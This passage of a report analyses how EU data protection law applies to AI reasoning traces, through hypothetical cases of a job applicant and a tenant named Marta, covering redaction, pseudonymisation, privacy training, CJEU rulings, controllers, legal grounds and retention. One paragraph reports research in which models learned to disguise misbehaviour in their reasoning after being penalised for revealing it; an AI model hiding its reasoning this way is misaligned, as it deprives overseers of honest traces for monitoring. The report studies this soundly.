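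A company could largely avoid this drawback by filtering only the copy it stores, after the model has answered. This is harder with agents, which reuse their earlier reasoning at the next step. The form of the redaction also affects what an auditor can learn. A placeholder marked "health condition" would still show that the agent had considered the applicant's health. Ahrend and colleagues' AI judges instead replaced the whole response with a notice, which would leave the auditor nothing to examine.

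### Replacing names before the model reads them

The employer could also remove the applicant's name before sending anything to the provider. *Reversible Pseudonymisation of Documents Sent to External LLMs* (2026) describes the usual method. Software on the user's machine replaces personal details with placeholders, keeps a list of which placeholder stands for which detail, and restores the details in the answer. The provider's trace would then contain a guess about the health of "Person 1". An auditor with the list could restore the name in a readable trace but not in an encrypted one.

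Anonymization reduces performance more on some tasks than on others. *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models* (2026) reports a severe drop on a test in which models had to combine several sources and ignore irrelevant ones. The study suggests that more capable models may lose more performance, because they make more use of specific names.

Replacing sensitive details can be safer than making them vaguer. *Say Something Else* (2026) compared the two approaches in 792 scenarios with seven leading models, though it studied conversations rather than traces. Substitutes gave the best balance of privacy and usefulness, while vague wording was often worse than no protection, partly because it led to follow-up questions. The advantage of substitutes was smaller in institutional settings, where the sensitive detail is often part of the request. The applicant's case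 has this problem, since the agent must take into account that she can't come on Thursdays. It doesn't need the detail about the hospital, so the employer could prevent the guess by passing on only the days when she is free.

### Reasoning on the user's device

If the employer runs the whole model on its own machines, no provider receives the trace. But the trace may contain just as much information about the applicant, and the employer alone is responsible for protecting it.

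Many devices can run only a small model, so some systems let that model consult a larger one in the cloud. *Ask Without Telling* (2026) found that removing the sensitive values from these requests did little to hide what the user was trying to do. The cloud model could still guess the purpose 93% to 99% of the time, compared with 94% to 99% when it received everything. When the small model rewrote its requests more thoroughly, it still completed every subtask in the researchers' own benchmark.

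A small local model can remove personal information from a request before a cloud model reasons about it, but how much it removes depends on how well it rewrites the request. In *P2Skill* (2026), the local model replaces a person's name with a role, such as "the applicant". Some identifying details still reached the cloud when the local model was Llama 3.2 3B. An auditor would also need the reasoning of both models, and the cloud provider might release only a summary of its model's reasoning.

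### Training the model

In *From Leaky Thoughts to Private Reasoning*, Puerto, Li and colleagues (2026) hypothesized that models leak private information because they don't follow instructions while reasoning. They trained six small open models on up to 3,000 examples unrelated to privacy. Some contained instructions to reason in bullet points, for instance, or in the voice of Albert Einstein. The researchers then used one set of trained adjustments for the reasoning and another for the answer, and tested whether the models would obey an instruction to keep secrets out of both.

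Privacy improved significantly in 11 of 12 comparisons. The largest gain was for Qwen3 14B in a test with passwords and confidential information, where the combined privacy score for reasoning and answers rose from 41% to 93%. The smallest model got worse on the same test, falling from 42% to 23%. All six models got worse at mathematics, and Qwen3 14B's accuracy fell from 45% to 28%. The loss was smaller on the privacy tasks, and some models became more useful there. The researchers think the small training set caused part of the damage and that a provider with more data could reduce it.

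*SALT* (2025) adjusts the numbers inside the model while it reasons, which avoids retraining. It reduced leakage in the reasoning of three open models without lowering output quality.

Both methods make the trace harder to interpret. If a trained model's trace doesn't mention the applicant's health, an auditor can't tell whether the model ignored her health or considered it without writing it down. Puerto and colleagues cite earlier research in which models learned to disguise misbehaviour after researchers penalised them for revealing it in their reasoning. They therefore trained their models on written examples and avoided reinforcement learning, which rewards or penalises what a model produces. They say it is still unknown how much training of this kind would make a trace less useful for monitoring.

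Only someone with access to a model's weights can use these methods, so the recruiter's employer couldn't apply them to Claude or GPT. The employer would have to rely on the provider to do the training and report the results honestly.

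## Is a reasoning trace personal data?

A trace that mentions a person almost always contains personal data, although some of its sentences may fall outside the definition. A copy that its holder can't read is a harder case. The classification matters because a company's duties under the GDPR apply only to personal data.

Suppose Marta asks a chatbot how to tell her landlord that her rent will be late. She mentions that she is having chemotherapy and that her brother Tomas, as guarantor, must pay if she doesn't. Before answering, the model writes a trace containing the sentences below. The last column gives the most likely classification if the provider can read the trace and knows who Marta is.

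| Sentence in the trace | Type of statement | Likely classification |
|---|---|---|
| "Marta's rent will be late this month." | Fact from the prompt | Personal data about Marta |
| "She is having chemotherapy." | Fact from the prompt | Special category data about Marta |
| "Her brother Tomas is the guarantor." | Fact from the prompt | Personal data about Marta and Tomas |
| "She sounds depressed, so the tone should be gentle." | Guess | Special category data about Marta |
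| "Tomas probably has debts, or she would have asked him for the money." | Guess | Personal data about Tomas, and about Marta |
| "Landlords respond better to a definite payment date." | General advice | Not personal data on its own |
| "'I'm writing to let you know' is friendlier than 'Please be advised'." | Choice of wording | Not personal data on its own |
| "Mentioning the chemotherapy might help, but she may want to keep it private." | Choice of wording | Special category data about Marta |

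### The definition, part by part

The GDPR defines personal data as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". This definition has four parts: there must be information, it must relate to someone, that someone must be a natural person, and it must be possible to identify them.

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) has held that "any information" covers opinions and assessments as well as facts. The information doesn't have to be true, so the sentence about Tomas's debts is information about him even if he owes nothing. Whether he can have it corrected is a separate question. It also doesn't matter that a machine wrote the sentence or that nobody has read it.

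A natural person is a living human being. Marta and Tomas qualify, and so does the landlord, unless the landlord is a company.

The words "relating to" need more explanation. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft that the board opened for consultation in July, describe three ways in which information can relate to a person:

- **Content:** the information is about the person, as a medical record is.
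- **Purpose:** the information is about something or someone connected with the person, and an organisation uses it, or is likely to, to evaluate or influence that person. The board's example is a car's service record that an employer could use to judge the mechanic.
- **Effect:** the information is about something else, but its use could affect the person's rights or interests. Location data that a taxi company collects to plan routes can also show when a driver takes a break.

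Any one of these is enough. Most of the sentences about Marta and Tomas relate to them by content. The guess about Tomas's debts could also relate to Marta by effect, since a landlord who doubted her guarantor might be less willing to wait for the rent.

The model's comparison of two opening phrases is about English wording and has no particular connection with the landlord. One could argue that it relates to him by purpose, because the model makes it in order to influence him, but that reading could stretch the test to cover everything in the trace. A general remark about friendly wording is also unlikely to meet the effect test, for which the EDPB requires a concrete possibility that someone could be treated differently because of the information.

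### Guesses as personal data

The GDPR does not define inferred data separately, so the same test determines whether a guess or a fact is personal data. The EDPB gives the example of the statement "Green is a popular colour", which is about nobody in particular. If someone concludes from it that Connor likes green, that conclusion is personal data about Connor, but the original statement remains anonymous.

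The same reasoning applies to Marta. "People having chemotherapy are often depressed" is a general statement, but when the model writes that Marta sounds depressed, it makes a statement about her. That statement is personal data even if the model's only evidence was the general one, although such weak evidence makes it less reliable.

The guess is probably special category data too, because the GDPR's definition of health data includes mental health. In its 2024 *Lindenapotheke* judgment, the CJEU held that online orders for pharmacy-only medicines were health data, even though the customer might have been buying for somebody else. The Court considered a certain degree of probability sufficient. In a Lithuanian case two years earlier, it had held that the stricter rules applied to publishing a partner's name, because the name could indirectly reveal a person's sexual orientation. Readers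 in both cases would have had to draw the sensitive conclusion themselves, whereas the model has already written it down in Marta's trace.

The model had already noted that Marta was having cancer treatment, which weakens the argument a provider might make that "sounds depressed" describes the tone of a message and isn't a statement about health. The argument would be better if the model had written "sounds upset".

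### Two precedents on assessments of people

Two CJEU rulings suggest different answers on whether an assessment of a person is that person's data. The Court decided both under the GDPR's predecessor, a directive with essentially the same definition of personal data.

*YS and Others* (2014) concerned people who had applied for residence permits in the Netherlands. After the authorities rejected YS's application, YS asked for a copy of an internal document that the immigration service had prepared (*Legal Analysis Not Personal Data*, by the law firm McCann FitzGerald). The document contained facts about the applicant and a legal analysis that applied the immigration rules to those facts. The ruling determined how far asylum seekers could use data protection law to see the documents behind a decision (Brouwer and Zuiderveen Borgesius, *Access to Personal Data and the Right to Good Governance*,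 2015).

The CJEU held that the facts were personal data but the analysis was not. The legal commentator Jacqueline Clover noted that this was so even where the analysis contained obvious personal data, such as a name or date of birth. Those details themselves remained personal data.

The Court gave two main reasons. First, it saw the analysis as, at most, information about how the authority had assessed and applied the law to the applicant's situation. Second, the right of access exists to let people check whether data about them is accurate and lawfully processed, and an applicant can't check a legal argument the way they can check a date of birth. EU Law Analysis (2014), a specialist blog, called the Court's treatment of the data protection issues "not very convincing".

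In *Nowak* (2017), a trainee accountant who had failed an Irish professional examination asked for his marked script. The CJEU held that his answers were his personal data. It held the same of the examiner's comments, because they assessed his performance and could affect his career. The examination questions were not his personal data.

The Court also held in *Nowak* that classification as personal data cannot depend on the fact that the candidate would then gain rights of access and correction. This is hard to reconcile with the second reason in *YS*, where the Court had used the purpose of those rights to narrow the definition. But the Court did not overrule *YS*, and cited it by way of contrast.

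### Which precedent fits a trace better

A trace resembles the Dutch document in form, since both are internal notes that lead to a result and neither was written for the person it discusses. A provider could argue that the trace is information about how the model reached its answer, just as the analysis in the Dutch document was information about how the authority applied the law.

The content of Marta's trace is closer to the examiner's comments. "She sounds depressed" assesses her rather than applying a rule to her, and the model treats her differently as a result, choosing a gentler tone. *Nowak* also suggests how to treat the remaining sentences. General advice about landlords resembles the examination questions, which the candidate had to answer but which contained no information about him.

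*YS* is more relevant when a model applies rules to a person. Suppose Marta also asks whether her landlord could end the lease. The trace records that the lease allows notice once rent is 14 days late, that her rent will be 16 days late, and that the landlord could therefore give notice. The 16-day delay is personal data about Marta, but under *YS* the model's interpretation of the lease is not. The conclusion is difficult to classify because it results from legal analysis but also describes Marta's position and could affect her home. A provider's argument from *YS* is stronger when more of the trace consists of this kind of reasoning.

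Anyone classifying a trace therefore has to look at individual sentences, and sometimes at parts of them. The last sentence in the table is a choice about wording, but it can't be separated from Marta's illness. It helps to ask whether a sentence would still make sense without Marta and Tomas. The comparison of the two opening phrases would, but the guess about depression would not.

The CJEU held in 2025 that personal opinions are "necessarily closely linked" to the people who express them. The law firm Burges Salmon compares this with *Nowak*, where the examiner's comments also related to the examiner who wrote them. A language model isn't a natural person and has no data protection rights, so its guess about Marta is personal data only because it describes her. If the model instead repeats Marta's opinion that her landlord is unreasonable, the sentence relates to Marta because she holds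 the opinion and to the landlord because it is about him.

Even if only some sentences in a trace are personal data, a provider that stores the trace as one block of text may have to protect all of it to the standard required for the details of Marta's chemotherapy. According to the EDPB, an organisation that keeps personal and anonymous data together, without handling them separately, should treat the whole dataset as containing personal data. It cites a similar CJEU ruling on special category data, in a case involving Meta. Classifying the sentences individually is still useful when someone asks for a copy or a correction.

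### Identifying Marta and Tomas

The remaining part of the definition is identifiability. According to the EDPB, identifying someone means distinguishing them from others in a given context, in a way that makes it possible to treat them differently. This doesn't require a full name. On a street where many people wear black suits and many walk dogs, the combination of a black suit and a dog may be enough to distinguish one person.

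A chatbot provider can usually identify Marta from her account. Tomas has no account, and the trace may not include his surname, but the provider may be able to identify him through Marta because he is her brother and guarantor. The provider is less likely to be able to identify Marta if she uses the chatbot without an account and gives only her first name. The combination of chemotherapy, late rent and a brother called Tomas might still be unique to her, but the provider would need more information to find her.

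In *Breyer* (2016), the CJEU considered how much outside help counts in identifying a person. The German government stored the IP addresses of visitors to its websites. The addresses changed over time, so the government couldn't tell from them who the visitors were, but the visitors' internet providers could. The Court held that the addresses were personal data for the government if it had legal means of obtaining the missing information, for example through the authorities after a cyberattack.

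*Breyer* also held that a means of identification doesn't count if the law prohibits it, or if it would take so much time, cost and labour that the risk of identification is insignificant in practice. The EDPB warns against relying too heavily on either exception. A contractual ban doesn't count as a legal prohibition, and even a legally prohibited means can be reasonably likely to be used if there is evidence that people are ignoring the prohibition.

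The Court developed this approach in *European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board* (*EDPS v SRB*, 2025). The board, an EU body that deals with failing banks, had invited the former shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular to comment on a decision about compensation. It labelled each comment with a random 33-digit code and sent 1,104 comments to the auditing firm Deloitte. Only the board could connect the codes with names. Several people complained that the board hadn't told them Deloitte would receive their data.

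In its press release, *The Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the concept* (2025), the CJEU explained that data of this kind isn't personal data in every case and for every person. Replacing names with codes may prevent a recipient from identifying anyone, so the same comment can be personal data for the board and anonymous for Deloitte. But the board still had a duty to tell people who would receive their data. That duty arose when it collected the comments, at which point it could identify the authors itself. The Court sent the case back to the lower court. (The dispute arose under a separate regulation for EU institutions, which the CJEU interprets in the same way as the GDPR.)

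### An encrypted trace that its holder can't read

Now suppose Marta had used a tenants' advice service that runs on a provider's model. The service stores the conversation with an encrypted trace. The service can't read the trace, but the provider can read it because it has the key.

The encryption makes little difference for the provider, which can decrypt the trace and read the details about Marta and Tomas. If the provider doesn't know which Marta this is, it may be able to find out from the advice service. *Breyer* suggests that this makes her identifiable, provided that the provider has a lawful and practical way to get the information.

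*EDPS v SRB* is an imperfect guide to the advice service's position. In that case, Deloitte could read the comments but didn't know who had written them, whereas the advice service knows who Marta is but can't read what the model wrote about her.

The better view is that the unreadable string is personal data for the service too, although the service could argue, with some logic, that the string gives it no information about anyone. The service can't learn from the string that the model thinks Marta is depressed. But it knows that the string came from Marta's request, keeps it with her conversation, and sends it back so that the model can continue advising her. The string can therefore affect how the service treats Marta even though nobody there can read it. The EDPB's guidance supports this view, because it distinguishes encryption, which is meant to be reversible, from anonymisation.

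The answer is less obvious if the service stores the string separately and removes every link to Marta. The EDPB says that a person may still be identifiable to an organisation that relies on decryption controlled by someone else. It also reads *EDPS v SRB* to mean that if an organisation is reasonably likely to pass data to a recipient who may be able to identify the person, the data is also indirectly personal for the organisation passing it on. A service keeps the string mainly to send it back to the provider. On Anthropic's newer models, the string works only with the conversation that preceded it, so a service that wants to use it again must be able to match it to that conversation.

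The service may also have a legal means of obtaining the contents. If the provider is its processor, the GDPR requires their contract to oblige the provider to help the service respond to data subjects' requests. The EDPB counts a legal right to obtain further information as a means reasonably likely to be used. It is debatable whether the contract clause entitles the service to a decrypted trace, but the clause makes it harder to argue that the service can never obtain the contents.

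The argument that the string is anonymous for the service has a further difficulty. According to the EDPB, data that a processor handles for a controller should be assessed from the controller's perspective. If the advice service is the controller and the string is anonymous from its perspective, then on a literal reading the provider's readable copy would also be anonymous while the provider was acting as a processor. The EDPB can't intend this, because its rule is meant to stop controllers from avoiding the GDPR by outsourcing. The rule makes sense only if the controller's perspective includes what its processor can do with the key. When the provider uses the trace for its own purposes, the trace is assessed from the provider's perspective.

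An encrypted trace could become anonymous if the provider destroyed the key and every readable copy, and the service removed the link to Marta. Even then, someone would have to consider whether the encryption could be broken. The EDPB recommends rechecking periodically, since identification tends to become easier as technology improves. A security failure can also affect whether a trace is anonymous, because people without the key may be able to read it. Matthew Green reported in May 2026 that content from a trace can appear in another customer's session.

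### Traces and model weights

Regulators have also disagreed about whether a model's weights contain personal data. This is a separate question, although the two are easy to confuse.

Hamburg's data protection authority argued in a July 2024 discussion paper that large language models don't store personal data. Training breaks text into tokens and turns it into mathematical relationships between them, which in the authority's view no longer contain information about a particular person. It concluded that storing a model is not in itself processing personal data. It accepted that the GDPR can apply to an AI system's inputs and outputs.

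The EDPB was more cautious in its Opinion 28/2024 that December, saying that a model trained on personal data isn't always anonymous and that regulators should examine each model individually. To count as anonymous, a model must carry only an insignificant risk that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set, directly or by questioning the model. The board took the same approach in its 2026 guidelines, which mention attacks that extract data from supposedly anonymous models.

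A stored trace doesn't raise this difficulty. The statement about Marta's depression is a sentence in a file about one conversation, so nobody has to extract it from billions of numbers. A regulator could accept Hamburg's whole argument about weights and still find that the trace contains personal data, because the model generated the trace from Marta's prompt. The numerical data that servers cache during a conversation is probably closer to the trace than to the weights, because it also comes from a single conversation.

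Both questions arise if the provider trains a model on the trace. Deleting the file would then remove the readable sentence, but the model's weights might retain some of its information. Whether the weights contained Marta's personal data would depend on how easily someone could extract it.

### The proposal to change the definition

Under the new definition that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, information would not be personal data for an organisation that couldn't identify the person it relates to using means it was reasonably likely to use. It also wouldn't become personal data for that organisation merely because a later recipient could identify the person.

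In a joint opinion of February 2026, data protection regulators objected to the proposed change to the definition of personal data. They wrote that the definition "should say what personal data is, instead of what it is not", according to IAPP. Wojciech Wiewiórowski, the European Data Protection Supervisor, warned that the change "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data", White reported.

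The member states' negotiating position keeps the existing definition of personal data, but they haven't abandoned the idea behind the proposal. *EU governments revise GDPR pseudonymized data rules in new digital package compromise* (Tar, 2026) describes a draft of 3 September under which pseudonymised data would not be personal data for an organisation unable to identify the individual. The position the governments agreed in October includes new rules on pseudonymisation, so *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) says the definition only appears unchanged. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position as a whole.

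The European Parliament hasn't yet agreed on its own position. In June, its lead negotiators published a draft report that left the Commission's change to the definition untouched, because they had included only what they could agree on quickly. Members then proposed more than 1,000 amendments to the package, according to Barczentewicz (2026) in *Brussels Tries to Fix the GDPR Without Making It Worse*. He thought Parliament was unlikely to agree on a position before February 2027, and Rudl also gives February as the expected date.

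Barczentewicz supports the Commission's change but thinks its practical importance is easy to overstate, because the EDPB now accepts that the same information can be personal data for one organisation and not for another. This is a fair point about most data, but for encrypted traces the Commission's text and the EDPB's guidelines still differ on whether data can become personal data for an organisation that passes it to someone who can identify the person. Under a recital in the Council of the EU's *Digital omnibus on GDPR/P2B* (2026), a collection of comments from governments, it becomes personal data only for the recipients who can identify the person. The EDPB says it can become personal data for the sender as well.

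The table applies both approaches to Marta's trace.

| Who holds the trace, and how | Under the EDPB's 2026 draft | Under the Commission's 2025 text |
|---|---|---|
| The provider, with the key and a way to identify Marta | Personal data | Personal data |
| The advice service, with the string stored in Marta's conversation | Probably personal data | Probably personal data, because the service knows who Marta is |
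| The advice service, with the string stored separately but still likely to go back to the provider | Probably personal data | Probably not personal data for the service |
| The advice service, with an unlinked string, after the provider has destroyed the key and all readable copies | Probably anonymous | Probably anonymous |

The two approaches produce different results only in the third row. Even there, a rule limited to pseudonymised data, like the one in the September draft, might not help the advice service. Pseudonymisation means separating data from the information needed to connect it with a person, so a string stored beside Marta's name isn't pseudonymised. The service would first have to separate the two, and it could then use the string to continue her conversation only if it kept a way to reconnect them.

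## Who is responsible for reasoning about people, and what legal ground do they need?

A company that controls a trace containing personal data needs a legal ground for each thing it does with the trace. One trace can have several controllers, because the role depends on who decides the purpose of each use.

### A private user and a chatbot

When Marta asks a chatbot about her rent, she chooses only the question. The provider is the data controller because it decides whether the model reasons, how long the reasoning trace stays on its servers and who may read it.

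The household exemption covers Marta while she uses the chatbot for her own affairs, even when she types in details about her brother Tomas. He can therefore use the GDPR against the provider, but not against her.

The exemption is narrow. In *Lindqvist* (2003), the CJEU refused it to a Swedish parish volunteer who had written about her colleagues on a public website. Marta would probably lose it if she posted the trace online, and it wouldn't cover her at all if she managed flats for a living and used the chatbot for that work.

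### A business customer and a provider

In the recruiter's case, the employer is the controller and the provider is its processor for answering. This includes writing, summarising and encrypting the trace, since a processor may choose technical details of this kind. The employer is therefore responsible for text that the provider won't let it read, and must rely on the provider's assurances to show that it complies.

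A provider that trains its own models on a customer's traces decides the purpose itself, so Article 28(10) makes it a controller for the training.

The provider's role is less clear when it looks for misuse. It can argue that it is only keeping the service secure, which Article 32 requires of processors too. That argument is convincing when the provider looks for intruders in a customer's account, but much less so when it searches for breaches of its own usage policy, possibly by the customer itself. The customer didn't ask for that search and often can't switch it off, so the provider is probably a controller for it. The employer then also needs a legal ground for sharing the applicant's data with a separate controller.

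### An agent and several outside services

Agents involve more companies, and their roles can change from step to step. Navaie's *From Rights to Runtime* follows an imaginary AI agent as it books a trip. The company running the agent is the controller for planning and booking. The payment firm, which acts on that company's instructions, is its processor. An outside aggregator that uses the data for its own further purposes is a controller for that stage. The paper recommends mapping roles from the actual workflow as well as the contracts.

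The company hosting the employer's mailbox would normally be a processor, like the model provider, but a public search engine that decides for itself how to use queries would be a controller. If the agent searched for the applicant's name together with "serious illness", the employer would have disclosed a guess about her health to another controller.

The employer may not know in advance which services the agent will call. Navaie proposes a software gate that blocks every outside call unless a rule permits it. In the example, a hotel service may receive the city, dates and room type, but the gate removes the passport number. But the sample code checks only the names of data fields, so it would miss a guess the agent wrote into a free-text search.

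### Legal grounds for four uses

The GDPR lists six legal grounds and doesn't rank them. A private provider will mostly use contract, legitimate interests or consent. The table gives the most plausible ground for each use of Marta's trace, leaving aside the extra rules on health data.

| Use of the trace | For Marta, who uses the chatbot | For Tomas, whom she mentions |
|---|---|---|
| Producing the answer | Contract | Legitimate interests |
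| Detecting misuse | Legitimate interests | Legitimate interests |
| Human review to improve answers | Consent, or legitimate interests with safeguards | Legitimate interests, if the provider can justify it |
| Training | Consent, or legitimate interests with safeguards | Legitimate interests, but harder to justify |

The contract ground covers only processing that is necessary for a contract with the data subject. In a 2023 case about Meta, the CJEU required the processing to be objectively indispensable to the contract's main purpose. Marta's trace arguably meets this standard, because the model uses it to produce the answer she asked for. One could object that the provider might have answered without reasoning, though probably less well. Keeping the trace for other purposes is harder to defend on this ground. Tomas has no contract with the provider, so the provider needs another ground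 for any processing of his data.

Consent must be specific, informed and freely given, and Marta must be able to withdraw it as easily as she gave it. She can't consent for Tomas. Consent also doesn't work for detecting misuse, because the people the provider wants to catch would refuse. A provider that trains on conversations unless users opt out is relying on legitimate interests rather than consent, which requires a positive act.

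The employer also needs a legal ground. The GDPR permits processing personal data to take steps that an applicant requests before entering a contract. That could cover finding her a new interview date, but it would not cover guessing why she needs one.

### Human review of conversations

*Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) reported in September that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and rate the replies. One aim was to make the model less sycophantic. The contractors don't see usernames, and OpenAI says it tries to remove personal information first but has acknowledged that sensitive details can get through.

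Constantin (2026) reports in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* that reviewers can see a summary of the user's stored "memories", which sometimes indicates where the user may live. OpenAI warns on its privacy filter page that the filter can miss uncommon identifiers.

It is unclear whether the contractors see the model's reasoning, though they don't need it to rate a reply. A contractor who did see Marta's trace would learn that she was having chemotherapy, which she had typed herself, and that the model had inferred she was depressed.

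### The legitimate-interests test, applied to human review

A provider may want contractors to read traces as well as replies to find out why some answers are poor. The EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2024* (2026), finalised in November, set out three conditions for relying on legitimate interests. The provider must meet all three, and should assess and document whether it does before the contractors start reading.

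The controller must first have a legitimate interest that is lawful, clearly articulated, and "present and effective". Finding the causes of bad answers should qualify, but keeping traces in case they are useful for some future research probably would not.

The review must also be necessary, so the provider can't use this ground if it could reasonably achieve its aim just as effectively in a way that intrudes less on people's rights. For example, contractors could read invented conversations, or only those of volunteers. According to Constantin, Anthropic says it uses human review for users who have switched the setting on. The provider might argue that volunteers and invented cases don't reveal the mistakes that occur in ordinary use, but it would still have to explain why its reviewers need the trace as well as the reply.

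Finally, the provider must weigh its interest against those of the people concerned. The EDPB lists the impact on them, their reasonable expectations and any extra safeguards among the relevant factors. Marta probably doesn't expect a stranger to read about her chemotherapy. A person who works with the ChatGPT prompts told Cox they didn't think users knew about the reviewers. Tomas has no expectations because he doesn't know the conversation took place.

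A provider could probably justify reviewing a small sample of traces if it had told users, removed names and excluded conversations about health. Routinely reading unfiltered traces would be very hard to justify, because the provider could get most of the benefit without doing so.

### What users must be told about reviewers

Constantin reported that when journalists asked OpenAI where it told users that people might read their chats, the company did not answer until after publication, when it pointed to a help page. Google tells users in Gemini that humans review some saved chats.

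Constantin argues that *EDPS v SRB* settles the main legal point, which is that OpenAI had a duty to inform users when it collected their conversations, whether or not a contractor could work out who wrote them. This is right, and the same duty would apply to traces. The judgment doesn't settle how specific the notice must be, though. Article 13 allows a controller to name categories of recipients, so a provider could argue that "service providers" is enough to cover contractors. But the notice must also explain the purposes clearly, and few users would gather from that phrase that strangers read their chats.

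### Training on traces

In its *DPC statement on AI agents* (4 December 2026), Ireland's Data Protection Commission said that training models on data that agents and similar tools extract from private messages does not comply with the GDPR. It called such training "a serious intrusion into the private space of users and non-users". Several companies had planned to train models this way but committed not to after talks with the regulator.

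The statement doesn't mention reasoning traces. But an agent that reads a mailbox may quote and paraphrase the messages in its trace, so a company that excluded the messages from training but trained on the trace would break the commitment in substance.

The regulator also said that companies may not train on special category data unless they fully comply with the GDPR. It has obtained commitments on this from several companies and is still discussing the issue.

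### Sensitive conclusions that nobody asked for

Suppose Marta tells a model that Tomas goes to a meeting every Tuesday and no longer comes to the pub, and the model writes in its reasoning that he is probably a recovering alcoholic. Marta didn't ask about his health, and the provider didn't want to know about it.

The provider might pass the legitimate-interests test and still breach Article 9, which bans processing health data and makes no exception for contract or legitimate interests. Marta could give explicit consent for data about her own illness, but typing it in may not count as explicit consent. None of the exceptions seems to cover the data about Tomas.

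The CJEU has read the prohibition broadly. In the leading case, *OT* (C-184/20, 2022), the Lithuanian dispute over partners' names, the court held that it was enough that readers could deduce something sensitive. In the 2023 Meta case, it added that the prohibition applies regardless of whether the information is correct or the company was trying to obtain it. The court again read the prohibition broadly in *Lindenapotheke* (2024). Taken literally, these rulings make the sentence about Tomas unlawful even if it is wrong and nobody ever reads it.

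### The case for tolerating incidental inferences

This result is impractical because it isn't always possible to predict whether a model's reasoning will reach a sensitive conclusion, and a provider that had to prevent every such conclusion could hardly offer a general-purpose chatbot.

The best precedent for a milder rule is *GC and Others* (C-136/17, 2019), about Google search results that linked to pages containing sensitive data. The CJEU held that the prohibition applied to a search engine, but only within its "responsibilities, powers and capabilities". Google therefore had to examine a link when someone asked for its removal, but did not have to check every page in advance. In May 2025, an appeal court in Cologne relied on similar reasoning in urgent proceedings when it refused to stop Meta from training AI on public posts.

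The EDPB's consultation draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) accept that *GC* can be relevant when a company incidentally collects sensitive data while gathering web pages for training. The company must take measures to prevent the collection and spread of such data and must assess each case separately.

The draft doesn't cover traces, and the analogy is imperfect. A search engine finds what other people have published, while the provider's own model wrote the sentence about Tomas. The provider can also train the model and filter or delete stored traces, so its "capabilities", and therefore its responsibilities, are greater than Google's were. It could plausibly rely on *GC* to excuse a stray guess in a trace that it soon deletes. That defence is weak once a classifier or reviewer has detected the guess, or once the provider has selected the trace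 for training.

### The proposed exemption for AI

The Digital Omnibus would deal with part of this problem. A leaked early version would have limited special category data to data that directly reveals a sensitive fact, according to Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus proposals to reform data and AI laws*. This limit would have helped providers with the guess about Tomas, but the European Commission removed it before publication.

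The published proposal instead adds an exception to Article 9 for developing and operating AI (wording reproduced in Council of European Dentists, 2026). Companies must take measures to avoid processing sensitive data, and must remove any they still find in training, testing or validation datasets or in the AI system or model. If removal would take disproportionate effort, other protections apply. The lawyers Michael and Kostekoglou (2026) call this a "measured departure" from the existing approach.

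According to *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026), the member states' version permits sensitive data only as an incidental remnant in training data. A company that can't delete such data must keep it out of outputs and away from third parties. On that description, the exemption might cover a guess about Tomas left over in a training set, but not one in a trace that the provider stores for other reasons. The exemption fits Marta's chemotherapy even less well, because the model deliberately uses that fact to advise her.

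A separate article, 88c in the Commission's text and 88bis in the member states', would state that companies may develop and operate AI on the basis of legitimate interests. noyb's *AI* (2026), a statement from the privacy campaign group, claims that companies' interests would then automatically prevail, even over people who had never been their customers. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects more cautiously that the article "could be read as creating a presumption of legality". Cornelißen notes that the balancing test would remain, because it is part of the legitimate-interests ground. Cornelißen has the better argument on the wording, but EDRi's concern is about how companies and courts would apply it, and Tomas's protection would depend on whether they still did the balancing.

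### People who never used the service

Article 14 applies when a controller obtains data from someone other than the data subject. The provider would normally have to tell Tomas within a month who it is, what data it holds about him, where it got the data and what it uses the data for.

The provider doesn't have to inform Tomas if doing so is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. The EDPB accepts that this exception can apply to web scraping, and it should usually apply in cases like his too. The provider may know only his first name and would have to investigate him to write to him. The letter would also reveal that his sister had been discussing his finances. If the exception applies, the provider must protect him in other ways, including by publishing a notice. A useful notice would say that the model may draw conclusions about people whom users mention, and explain how those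 people can object.

The employer can't use this excuse with the applicant, because it already has her contact details. It can tell her, before the agent opens her messages, that an AI system will read them. The Data Protection Commission warns that people who write to someone who uses an AI agent are unlikely to know that the agent may read what they send.

### What the Irish regulator asks of AI companies

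Many large technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland, so Ireland's Data Protection Commission leads their supervision in the EU. Its report *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) covers about 180 AI products and services from 2021 to 2025. According to the commission's announcement (2026), the companies it supervised include OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and DeepSeek.

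Most of this work happens before a product launches. Companies take part voluntarily. They submit briefings, risk assessments and descriptions of their safeguards, and usually receive recommendations. The regulator can also intervene urgently if a company leaves serious risks unaddressed. The report focuses on legitimate interests as a legal ground for training, and on transparency.

Transparency issues arose in 72% of decisions by the Irish DPC's supervision team (Woollacott, 2026, *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements*). Some companies had withheld information for reasons they considered legitimate, for example because fraudsters who understood a detection system could evade it. Providers could give the same reason for withholding information about how they monitor traces for misuse. The regulator generally holds that explanations given after processing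 don't make up for failing to inform people beforehand. It also objects to notices that are hard to find or that sit in features people don't use, which is a problem for any provider that discloses human review only on a help page.

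## How long may reasoning be kept, and does safety monitoring justify keeping it?

The GDPR's storage limitation rule doesn't specify how many days a company may keep a reasoning trace, so the limit depends on what the company needs the trace for. Safety monitoring can justify keeping traces for a short, fixed period, and for longer in the few cases that need investigation, but it is a weak reason for keeping every trace indefinitely.

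### Purpose, necessity, period and deletion

The recruiter's agent wrote its trace to find three interview dates. That purpose ends once the recruiter has sent the invitation. To keep the trace any longer, the employer needs another purpose, which it should have chosen before the agent started work.

The employer must then ask whether it needs the trace at all. A record that the agent searched the mailbox and ruled out Thursdays would explain its answer without mentioning a serious illness, so keeping that record instead fits the principle of data minimisation better. Article 25 of the GDPR requires companies to build such limits, including limits on storage time, into their systems by default. Article 13 requires them to tell people how long their data will be stored, or the criteria for deciding this.

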